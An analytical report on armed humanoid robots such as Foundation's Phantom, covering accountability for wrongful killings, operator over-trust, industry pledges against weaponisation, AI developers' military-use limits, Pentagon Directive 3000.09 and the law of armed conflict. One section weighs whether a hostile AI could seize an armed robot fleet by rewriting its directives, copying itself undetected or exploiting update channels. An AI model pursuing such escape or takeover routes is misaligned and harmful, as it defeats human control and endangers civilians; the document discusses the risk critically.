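Suppose an autonomous Phantom kills a farmer because its software misidentified his rake as a rifle. The soldier who switched the robot on didn't choose to shoot him, the commander relied on tests the robot had passed, and the engineer who trained the software has never heard of the farmer's village. TIME calls this a legal vacuum, and Bonnie Docherty of Harvard told the magazine that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits".

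Horowitz answers that the commander who sent the robot remains responsible. The robot could also record video, its software's calculations and the time of each command, which would be better evidence than a soldier's memory. Both points have merit, but a commander can be responsible without being criminally guilty. Criminal guilt usually requires intent or recklessness, and a commander who trusted a well-tested machine may have shown neither. In that case, the farmer's family would know who made the decision, but nobody would be punished.

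A person in the loop narrows this gap, because the operator at least saw the farmer and approved the shot. Hacking widens it again. TIME raises the possibility that an enemy could hijack robots and commit untraceable atrocities. An army that carelessly killed civilians could also blame a hacker, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim without the robot's records.

Peter Asaro, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would object even to a robot that never made mistakes. He told TIME that killing by machine is a question of human dignity, because machines aren't moral agents and will never understand what they are doing. A bomb doesn't understand either. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that making a land mine is no morally better than making a more intelligent weapon. That is a good reply to anyone who accepts land mines, but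 most countries have banned mines that target people, partly because a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it.

### Wars without coffins

Kavanagh's larger worry is that robots would make wars easier to start. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," she told TIME. The article gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending an American warship through it would be a bold step because sailors might die. Sending an uncrewed submarine, or sinking one, feels less confrontational, but the two sides could then keep retaliating until people died.

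Foundation's founders think robots would have the opposite effect. Pathak told the BBC that a fleet of humanoid soldiers could be a major deterrent, and LeBlanc compared giant robot armies to nuclear arsenals that cancel each other out. The nuclear comparison is weak because nuclear weapons deter through the threat of a war that would be unbearable for both sides, whereas robots are built because losing them is bearable. LeBlanc also imagined battles between droids as "an economic conflict", but once one side ran out of droids, its people would face the other side's machines.

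Pathak told TIME he considers a cold war "genuinely a good thing" because it makes everybody innovate quickly, and he wants China, America and everyone else to have humanoids. That doesn't help the argument, because governments that are much less cautious about using force would have them too.

A better reply to Kavanagh is that her argument applies to anything that protects soldiers. Body armour and evacuation helicopters also reduce casualties, and hardly anyone would take them away to make governments more reluctant to fight. Robots differ in degree, because an army made entirely of them could attack with almost no casualties on its own side, and voters might barely notice. A few dozen Phantoms wouldn't have that effect, and drones have already moved warfare in this direction. Kavanagh's concern applies mainly to the hundreds of thousands of humanoids Pathak hopes for.

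### Operators who press yes

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't help much if the person approves everything. In March 2003, near the Iraqi border, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired. They had about a minute to decide, roughly the time Pathak has in mind.

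In the earlier neighbourhood example, the number of civilians targeted depends heavily on the operator. If she reviews the 68 flagged people and catches nine in ten of the software's mistakes, about five of the 49 civilians remain as targets. If she is tired or trusts the software too much and catches only one in five, about 39 remain. Both operators are "in the loop", so Foundation could describe both arrangements in the same words.

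Software that is usually right may make the problem worse, because an operator is likely to pay less attention when mistakes are rare. If she sees that most flags are wrong, she soon learns to check them. But at the front, where 99.7% of the flags were correct, she might approve several hundred in a row before the first civilian appeared, and by then she may no longer be checking carefully enough to notice.

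Armies can reduce this risk. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to check that screeners are paying attention, and an army could similarly send its operators fake targets with the gun disconnected. It could also limit how many robots each operator supervises and hide the software's label until the operator has judged the target herself. These measures take time and staff, which Pathak wants to save. Removing the operator would end the careless approvals, but all 49 civilians would remain targets.

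### Could an AI seize the robots?

Pathak dismisses the idea of an AI takeover of armed humanoids, first because he thinks a hostile AI would prefer drones or nuclear weapons. According to Politis, he also told Euronews that the AI would have to rewrite its own directives, improve itself and copy itself without relying on large computer clusters that people could detect, and that the industry is "probably like three, four, maybe five hops away from that".

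He is right about today's Phantom. An AI that seized every MK-1 would have a small number of slow robots that can't get up when they fall, and it could do far more harm with a few hundred drones. But his argument weakens as Foundation succeeds. The company wants to build humanoids by the tens of thousands, and LeBlanc told TIME that they should be able to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". Drones need somebody to charge, arm and repair them. Capable humanoids could do that work, so a hostile AI might want them as well as drones, for the same reasons an army does.

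The estimate of three to five hops is also hard to use because Pathak did not say how long each hop would take. Five hops might take many years or very few. A robot sold in 2027 could still be in service when the industry reaches the last one.

TIME warns that an enemy could hijack a whole fleet through back doors in its software, and eWeek notes that hacked communications could have the same result. Neither would require a self-replicating AI. Pathak worries more about people misusing AI, which he calls "AI terrorism", and he is probably right that this is more urgent than a takeover by an AI acting for itself. But a networked fleet of armed humanoids would be an obvious target for an AI-assisted cyberattack, so his concern about misuse is also a reason to worry about a takeover, which he plays down.

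In February LeBlanc compared the robots to a shotgun, according to eWeek. "In the hands of a criminal, it's terrifying," he said, while in a sheriff's hands "it could be a godsend". A criminal has to steal shotguns in person, but a hacker who got into the system that sends Phantoms their software updates might take control of thousands at once. If each gun had a mechanical lock and a soldier kept the key, the hacker couldn't fire the guns of robots in storage, but could still fire the unlocked guns of robots already on a mission.

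## The robotics industry's pledges against arming robots

Several well-known makers of walking robots have promised not to arm them, so they don't have to settle who decides when one fires. Pathak told the BBC it is dangerous that more companies aren't following Foundation. The promises have changed since 2014, and an armed Phantom could be allowed under one version but prohibited under another.

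### Clearpath in 2014

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company with 56 employees, came out against autonomous weapons on 13 August 2014. It was probably the first company to do so, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014). Ryan Gariepy, a co-founder, defined a killer robot as a system in which no person makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. Clearpath kept its military customers, including the American and Canadian defence departments, and planned to continue selling them autonomous machines for jobs such as logistics and reconnaissance.

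Gariepy granted that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a person, an argument LeBlanc later made for the Phantom. But Gariepy didn't believe a robot would ever step in to stop an inhumane order. He objected to machines deciding to kill, so a Phantom whose operator fired its rifle by remote control wouldn't have met his definition of a killer robot.

In August 2017 Gariepy and other founders signed an open letter on autonomous weapons to the countries negotiating at the UN. Clearpath Robotics' *Clearpath founder signs open letter* (2017) describes it as the first joint position by AI and robotics companies on the subject. A list of signatories on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, includes James Chow, the founder of UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker.

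### The letter of October 2022

Six companies signed the next letter: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree now make humanoids. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said he was worried about individuals improvising ways to arm robots that anyone could buy, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). He also had a commercial reason, since people who fear robots won't want them at work or at home.

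The full text is in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Each promise leaves something open.

| What the companies promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them | What "weaponise" means, and whether they may build a special-purpose robot with a gun |
| Not to support others who do so | Whether repairs and software updates count as support |
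| To review customers' intended uses "when possible" | What happens if a customer changes its plans after the sale |
| To explore technical features that would reduce the risk | Any deadline, or any duty to install the features |

The companies also exempt "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The exemption presumably covers missiles, armed drones and bomb-disposal robots. It is less clear whether it covers a robot dog with a rifle, because one had appeared at an American trade show a year earlier.

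No one enforces the letter, which names no inspector and sets no penalty. ZME Science's *Major tech companies pledge against robot weaponization* noted that the companies hadn't worked out how to stop customers from arming their robots. Nothing in the letter binds a signatory's new owner, which matters because Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023. The signatories wrote that their commitment wasn't enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

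The 2022 promise rules out arming a general-purpose robot even if a person fires every shot, so a remotely controlled Phantom with a rifle would break it, though Clearpath's 2014 statement would allow it. Clearpath's statement would forbid a tracked gun turret that chose its own targets, but the 2022 promise might not, because a turret isn't a general-purpose robot.

The letter's pledge is also harder to keep for humanoids than for robot dogs. Arming a robot dog means bolting on a gun and wiring up the trigger, and the manufacturer can refuse to help. A humanoid with good hands can pick up a rifle without any modification, so its maker would have to control what the software lets the hands do, even though customers want to teach the robot new tasks by demonstration.

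Explosives are another difficult case. The Independent (Uganda) reports that Foundation was due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on forcing entry, in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors. The explosives are meant to open the doors, and using a robot would spare a Marine from standing next to them. But a robot that can attach explosives to a door can also leave them beside a person. Dallas police killed a gunman that way in 2016, using a robot designed for bomb disposal.

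### Robot dogs with guns

The pledge hasn't kept guns off four-legged robots. Ghost Robotics, an American company that didn't sign, sells robot dogs to armed forces. In October 2021, the weapons maker SWORD International showed one with a rifle on its back at an Army trade show in Washington. Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company didn't dictate how government customers used its robots. The company did restrict who could buy them, selling only to the United States and allied governments.

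A company in China released a video of a drone lowering a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. The video was circulating within weeks of the pledge, according to an update to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). In May 2024, Chinese soldiers took robot dogs armed with rifles to a joint exercise in Cambodia.

Other people have also armed the signatories' products. In 2021 the art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let people fire it over the internet, which annoyed the company. In 2023 US Marines in California fired a rocket launcher from a robot that looked like a Unitree Go1. The armed dogs in Cambodia also looked like Unitree's. The pictures don't show who sold the robots or fitted the weapons, so they aren't evidence that Unitree broke its pledge. But the Go1 cost only a few thousand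 dollars, and a company selling robots at that price can't investigate every buyer.

A manufacturer's refusal still makes arming a robot harder, because anyone without the maker's help has to work out how to control the robot, repair it and handle the recoil. This is a minor obstacle for a large army, but it could stop a lone amateur, the kind of person Playter had in mind. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps told the BBC in June 2026 that armed four-legged robots had not yet appeared much in active warfare.

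### The humanoid makers in 2026

None of the three signatories that make humanoids appears to have withdrawn from the pledge, but none appears to have publicly renewed it this year. The BBC and Duncan both said that other leading companies refuse to arm robots. Selling a robot to an army doesn't break the pledge as long as the robot stays unarmed and the maker doesn't help to arm it.

Many of the newer humanoid companies never signed these pledges. eWeek contrasts Foundation with Tesla, Apptronik and 1X, which have concentrated on industrial and commercial work. That is a business choice they could change without breaking a promise. Tesla didn't answer TIME's repeated questions about whether it was preparing its Optimus robot for military use.

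Figure AI went further than most companies by ruling out military work in its 2022 founding plan. Colby Adcock, a Figure board member and the founder's brother, also runs Scout AI, the defence company whose software found and destroyed a vehicle without human help. Adcock told TIME that humanoids are "probably a couple years out" from combat. His two roles suggest that Figure could easily reverse its policy against military work, though they don't show that it is doing so.

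Foundation says it is the only US firm developing humanoids specifically for a broad range of defence applications, according to Hiru News. That claim depends heavily on the words "firm" and "broad", because Robert Griffin's institute in Florida, IHMC, is building a humanoid for the Navy, and its robot Alex won a prize in the Army's contest. InternetUA reports that Alex has ballistic protection, actuators that withstand impacts, and a mix of AI and human control. These features make it sound at least as military as the Phantom. But IHMC is a non-profit laboratory, and the BBC describes its military-funded work as non-combat.

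The Army contest attracted 103 proposals, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026), in *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索*. Many were probably for parts, since the Army also invited entries for batteries, sensors and software. But the U.S. Army announcement shows that the Army asked for "prototype militarized humanoids", so Foundation is probably not the only company that has considered building one. It may be the only US company publicly offering a complete humanoid for fighting as well as support work.

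Boston Dynamics built PETMAN, a humanoid for testing the Army's chemical protection suits, more than a decade before the Phantom, and Boardwalk was studying a resupply humanoid for the Army before Foundation existed. Foundation is therefore wrong to present the Phantom, as TIME reported it does, as the world's first humanoid developed specifically for defence. Boston Dynamics, a pioneer of military humanoids, is also a leading opponent of arming them.

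### "China doesn't share that"

Pathak gives two main reasons for rejecting the pledge. He told Duncan that no one else shares the refusal to weaponise robots, naming China and Russia, and that a peaceful world comes from "being strong". Assembly Magazine also quotes him as saying that refusing "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". If he is right, an American company that keeps its robots unarmed makes nobody safer and leaves American soldiers worse off.

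Unitree, a Chinese company, signed the 2022 letter, and the founder of UBTECH, another Chinese company, signed the one in 2017. In July 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, carried an article that called for research into the law and ethics of military humanoids and warned that faulty ones could kill indiscriminately. Pathak's claim in *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* that China isn't having the same debate is therefore too sweeping.

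Pathak has a stronger case if he means governments. Neither signature binds the Chinese army, which showed in the Cambodia exercise that it is willing to put rifles on robots. Chinese researchers are now trying to move humanoids from the laboratory to the battlefield, according to TechSpot's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat* (2026). Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, likewise describes China as exploring the idea, which is far from having a humanoid force.

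Fankhauser told the BBC that it was "fanciful" to expect China to fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan broke out today, though he thought that could change in five or ten years. China's most impressive robot displays have taken place in controlled settings.

Russia has shown less restraint and made less progress. In April 2017 Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, released a video of a Russian humanoid called FEDOR firing two pistols. Two years later Russia sent the robot to the International Space Station. TIME lists Russia among the countries developing humanoid soldiers but gives no details, and the armed robots Russia has sent into Ukraine run on wheels or tracks. Nine years after the video, no humanoid is known to have fired a gun in a war, which is a reason to be cautious about treating such demonstrations as a sign of imminent battlefield use.

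China and Russia may want fighting machines more as they run short of young people. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, summarises the writer Urbanski's argument that China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050 and that Russia has had about 1.4 million soldiers killed or wounded in Ukraine. The shortage is a good reason to build robots of some kind, but it doesn't favour humanoids over drones, which are cheaper and already work.

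The American government doesn't share the robot makers' restraint either. In November 2026 the United States joined Russia and Israel in opposing stronger UN rules on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

### A hundred thousand Phantoms

Pathak's second reason, that strength deters, depends on having many robots. He suggested to Forbes that a demonstration of 100,000 Phantoms could prevent wars altogether, according to TechCentral.ie. Building that many would take two and a half years at 40,000 a year, the rate Pathak told the BBC he wanted to reach by the end of 2027. It would take 20 years at 5,000 a year, which Focal News later reported as the target for 2027. The robots would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each, and Pathak told TIME that the price would probably fall below $20,000 only once the company had reached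 half a million robots.

An opponent could counter the Phantoms with small attack drones instead of matching them. If each drone costs $500, an army could buy two million for $1 billion, or 20 for every Phantom. Not all of them would hit, but a humanoid walking in the open is an easy target. The Phantoms would need good protection from drones to deter an enemy that could otherwise destroy them for a tenth of their price.

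Critics reply that arming first would speed up the race Pathak wants to win. The two sides disagree about how much China's decision depends on America's. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 60% chance of fielding armed humanoids by 2040 if the United States holds back, and a 90% chance if the United States goes first. There would then be a 60% chance that restraint would leave America behind, as Pathak argues, and a 30% chance that American robots would create the threat they were meant to answer. Nobody knows the real percentages, but Pathak's argument is strongest if China is about equally likely to field armed humanoids either way, and he has offered no evidence that it is.

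He has also chosen to compete where China has an advantage. He told NewsNation that the United States matched China in humanoid research but lagged in manufacturing. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Vision of Humanity. If both countries built humanoid armies, the one better at mass production would probably have the larger army.

An early American lead might not last anyway. Martina's *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations the US military had helped fund. In July 2026 the United States banned humanoids made abroad (AFP, *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, 2026). The ban could protect Foundation from Chinese competition in the US, but it doesn't stop Chinese engineers from learning from American research.

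Pathak says the humanoid arms race is already happening. The UN and the Red Cross partly agree. Keaten (2026) reports in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that in August 2026 they said a race toward greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway". Pathak concluded that America should arm its robots, while the UN and the Red Cross concluded that countries urgently need binding limits, so the existence of a race doesn't settle the argument.

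The United States could also prepare for armed humanoids without being the first to arm them. The hardest parts to build are the legs, the hands, the battery and software that can handle an unfamiliar house, and a company can develop all of them on a robot that carries water. Foundation would still need time to test aim and recoil, so waiting would delay an armed version. But a country with thousands of reliable unarmed humanoids could arm them much sooner than a country with none. Pathak's argument therefore supports building humanoids more than it supports starting weapons tests in 2027.

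His reasoning is common among defence startups, which benefit from it financially. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, also argues that investing in military technology deters unnecessary wars, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. The Bulletin found that nine AI companies with Pentagon ties raised their defence lobbying spending from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. This financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence about what China would do, though it doesn't make the argument false.

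### Limits set by AI developers

Companies that make AI models have set their own limits on military use, and one of them has suffered for it. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to the weapons use because Claude wasn't yet dependable enough to make life-and-death decisions, a concern similar to Gariepy's doubts about reliability. The limit on weapons could therefore loosen as the model improves.

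Trump administration officials wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "any lawful purpose". On 28 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. On 4 March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the first time the government had used that designation against an American company, according to Vision of Humanity. An appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the label, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

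Anthropic put its limits in a contract, which gave them more force than the robot makers' letter. It can also change how its model behaves, whereas a company that has sold a robot outright may never learn what the buyer did with it. But in Anthropic's court case, the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). A robot maker that could remotely switch off an armed robot might face the same objection.

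OpenAI kept working with the Pentagon and said it had secured protections against the use of its technology in autonomous weapons. The principles it published in the summer of 2026 ruled out using its technology in weapons unless people give an "appropriate" degree of authorisation and set the weapon's operating limits. Duncan points out that much of the debate depends on the meaning of words like "appropriate". An officer who authorised a Phantom to search one house for one hour would have set its limits, but OpenAI's wording leaves open whether a person would also have to approve each shot.

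Some people at OpenAI weren't satisfied. A top robotics expert was among a handful of people who resigned from AI companies during the dispute, according to Duncan. Protesters also left body bags outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

These limits may not affect the Phantom, since Pathak thinks an open language model could plan its tasks. Foundation could run one on its own computers, where the model's developer can't see what the robot is doing or cut off access.

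## American policy and international law

Company pledges do not bind the Pentagon, and Foundation rejects them. If the U.S. military used an armed Phantom, the robot would come under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and the law of armed conflict, which applies to every army. Neither forbids such a robot. How closely officials would have to examine it depends mostly on whether a person or the robot picks its targets.

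### What the directive says

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), made only modest changes, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it, so a robot with a human on the loop counts as autonomous.

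A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, and choose the moment to fire. The operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. For a Phantom, "the three men who just ran into that house" would probably be a specific group, while "anyone carrying a rifle" would be a class.

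Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although news reports often say it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. The primer cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. It also states that American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief.

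A commander who sent a Phantom into one house for one hour, knowing who was inside and how the robot behaves, might therefore meet the standard even if nobody watched the search. Releasing the robot in a crowded market probably wouldn't meet it. The directive doesn't specify where the line falls between those cases, so the standard is adaptable but hard to enforce.

The directive's more concrete rules require a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers must try it against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures, presumably including simple concealment such as a cardboard box. The directive also orders rigorous testing of AI and more tests after software changes, but it leaves the detailed methods to other offices and sets no maximum error rate. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up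 For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

### Seven versions of the Phantom

The table applies the 2023 text to seven ways of using the robot.

| What the Phantom does | Category | Needs senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries supplies, unarmed | Outside the directive | No |
| Fires when an operator aims and shoots | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
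| Aims by itself, but an operator approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Picks the moment to shoot a man the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires unless a supervisor objects | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots any armed man it finds in a house | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots at drones attacking other robots, with a supervisor | Autonomous, but probably exempt | Probably not |

Pathak's idea of sending humanoids "directly to the target" might not require senior approval. If an operator had named a specific man in advance, the Pentagon could argue that a person had selected the target. Lawyers could respond that the robot makes the selection when it picks that man out of a group of four. A mistake by the software would be just as deadly under either interpretation.

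His exception for emergencies would put the whole robot in a different category under the directive, which requires senior approval for any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, apart from the exempt uses. A Phantom that normally waited for a person to authorize a shot, but could shoot someone on its own when time was short, would need that approval however rarely it did so.

The robot's classification depends largely on what the military intends it to do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous purely because of policy. Two Phantoms with identical software could likewise fall into different categories because their orders differed. The directive offers some protection against abuse by barring commanders from switching a semi-autonomous weapon to choosing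 human targets without the approval it would have needed had that been its original use.

The exemption from senior approval covers supervised weapons that fire at objects, such as drones, to defend occupied installations, vehicles or ships with people aboard, and remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. A Phantom protecting other robots from drones would probably qualify. One protecting soldiers walking beside it would apparently need approval, because the soldiers are neither an installation nor a vehicle, even though the case for automatic fire is much stronger there.

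### Approval by senior officials

The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the undersecretary for acquisition takes the place of the undersecretary for research.

At the first stage, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets, and that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they require that tests have covered realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

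This process probably wouldn't delay weapons tests in 2027. Formal development usually begins after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Pentagon could therefore test a target-selecting Phantom on a range before either approval. The directive doesn't apply to a company testing its own robot on private land or to a Ukrainian brigade, though Foundation would almost certainly need US government permission to export an armed robot.

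Approval for deployment lapses if the software, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, so a Phantom approved for trenches far from civilians would probably need a new approval before it searched houses in a town. Foundation also plans to keep updating its software, which could sometimes require a new approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of "urgent military need". A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the current one, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The Pentagon must also send Congress a yearly report on approved autonomous weapons through 2029.

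Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the officials are. According to Human Rights Watch, no weapon had publicly gone through the process as of 2019. The group called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

### The June memorandum

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required him to review it every year.

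The memorandum doesn't specify how much human judgement the new version should require. It calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. This is compatible with strict human control, but the memorandum also criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI, and two rounds of approval by senior officials would be an obvious candidate.

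Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or change it significantly without federal knowledge and approval. If the Army removed the step in which a person approves each shot, Foundation couldn't secretly restore it with a software update or switch the robots off in protest. Foundation could therefore keep its promise that people will decide when to fire only as long as the customer agreed. The clause also covers adversaries, so a Phantom fleet that hackers could take over would violate the policy.

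Experts disagree about what the update should change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, a program that told a Phantom's operator whom to shoot would face scrutiny even if the operator pulled the trigger. This change would be sensible because an operator who approves nearly everything the program recommends adds little protection.

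No new version had become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, though the law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days. The 2023 text is still the best public guide, but Foundation can't assume it will still apply to a Phantom in 2027.

The Pentagon has moved ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would use such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

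### The Senate bill

Congress could put some of these rules into law so that the Pentagon couldn't change them by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Under the draft, the military would have to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomy while keeping commanders and operators responsible for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

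It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If an autonomous Phantom shot a farmer, those records could help investigators find out why. The requirement that people can stop the weapon is harder to meet, because jamming could cut off the supervisor. Under a cautious reading, the robot would have to hold its fire whenever that happened.

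The draft would also write the Pentagon's approval process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would struggle to run the hundreds of trials needed to find a humanoid's rare failures.

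Senator Gillibrand wanted stricter limits, but the committee rejected the strictest of them, Duncan reported. Her separate bill of 2 June included a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The committee's draft omits that ban but forbids AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of the draft's language came from a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Both parties therefore support some rules on autonomous weapons, but not a requirement that a person approve every shot.

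The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the bill then went to the House floor. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, later described the legislation as "almost done". President Trump had apparently not signed a final version by early December. The Senate committee's rules are not binding until he does, and negotiators from the two chambers could still weaken or drop them.

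### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has no special rules for humanoids. It applies to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Its main rules on protecting civilians are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Ukraine and Russia are parties to it. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, yet accepts the basic duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm. Directive 3000.09 also requires anyone who operates or orders the use of an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war.

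The principle of distinction allows attackers to target combatants and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, but not other civilians. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 of the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023.

Suppose a Phantom's software estimates a 70% probability that the long object in a man's hand is a rifle. The law has no rule on whether 70% leaves too much doubt, so somebody has to set the threshold before the mission. That decision is partly legal, and an engineer in San Francisco shouldn't make it alone.

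Whether using the robot to choose targets is lawful depends as much on where it is used as on how accurate it is. In the earlier example, a robot with 95% accurate software would flag 49 civilians in a town as combatants, along with 19 actual combatants. Relying on it to choose targets there would almost certainly be unlawful, but doing so at a front line with almost no civilians might be lawful.

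Attackers must also spare fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they don't resist or try to escape. The wounded are harder for software to recognize, because a man lying injured beside his rifle may never raise his hands.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a sniper is firing from a flat with a family in the next room. Stopping him may save several lives if he is shooting at soldiers. If he is shooting only at a Phantom, the army may lose a $100,000 machine, and preventing that loss would justify far less risk to the family.

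The robot's cameras can't show how much the sniper matters to the rest of the battle. A commander could make that judgement in advance and forbid the robot to fire through walls, for example. This works until something changes, such as more civilians taking shelter in the building. Pathak's argument about precision carries legal weight, but somebody still has to compare the harm with the advantage.

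**Precautions.** Attackers must take all feasible steps to check their target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful. What counts as feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker. A soldier facing an armed man may not be able to wait safely for a better look, but a robot can. An army with Phantoms might have to be more careful than an army without them, since it could no longer say that checking was too dangerous.

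The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet once the robot loses its link to the operator. If a family then enters the house, the operator can't call the robot back. Either the robot's software must detect the family and stop, or the commander must keep the mission so short and confined that such a change is unlikely.

**Weapons review.** Article 36 of the protocol requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Ukraine would have to conduct this review if it developed or adopted an armed Phantom. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy, and the directive requires one even for a semi-autonomous weapon. A rifle would pass easily, so the review would focus on the software, the sensors and the places where the army planned to use the robot. Lawyers would need error rates for the software and sensors working together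 in those places, which Foundation has not published.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party UN treaty that restricts weapons judged too cruel or indiscriminate. In 1995, parties to the treaty banned lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons had spread to the battlefield. That gives campaigners some reason to hope for an early ban on autonomous weapons.

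The main obstacle is that the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The campaign has had large majorities in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later another by 166 to 3. These resolutions called for reports and consultations and didn't restrict any weapon. The United States supported the first, but in November 2025 it was one of five countries that voted against a new text, which the Assembly's disarmament committee backed with 156 votes.

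In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree by 2026 on a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and can't comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He again called for a ban under international law in Geneva in July 2026, where, according to Duncan, he said that "some decisions must remain forever human."

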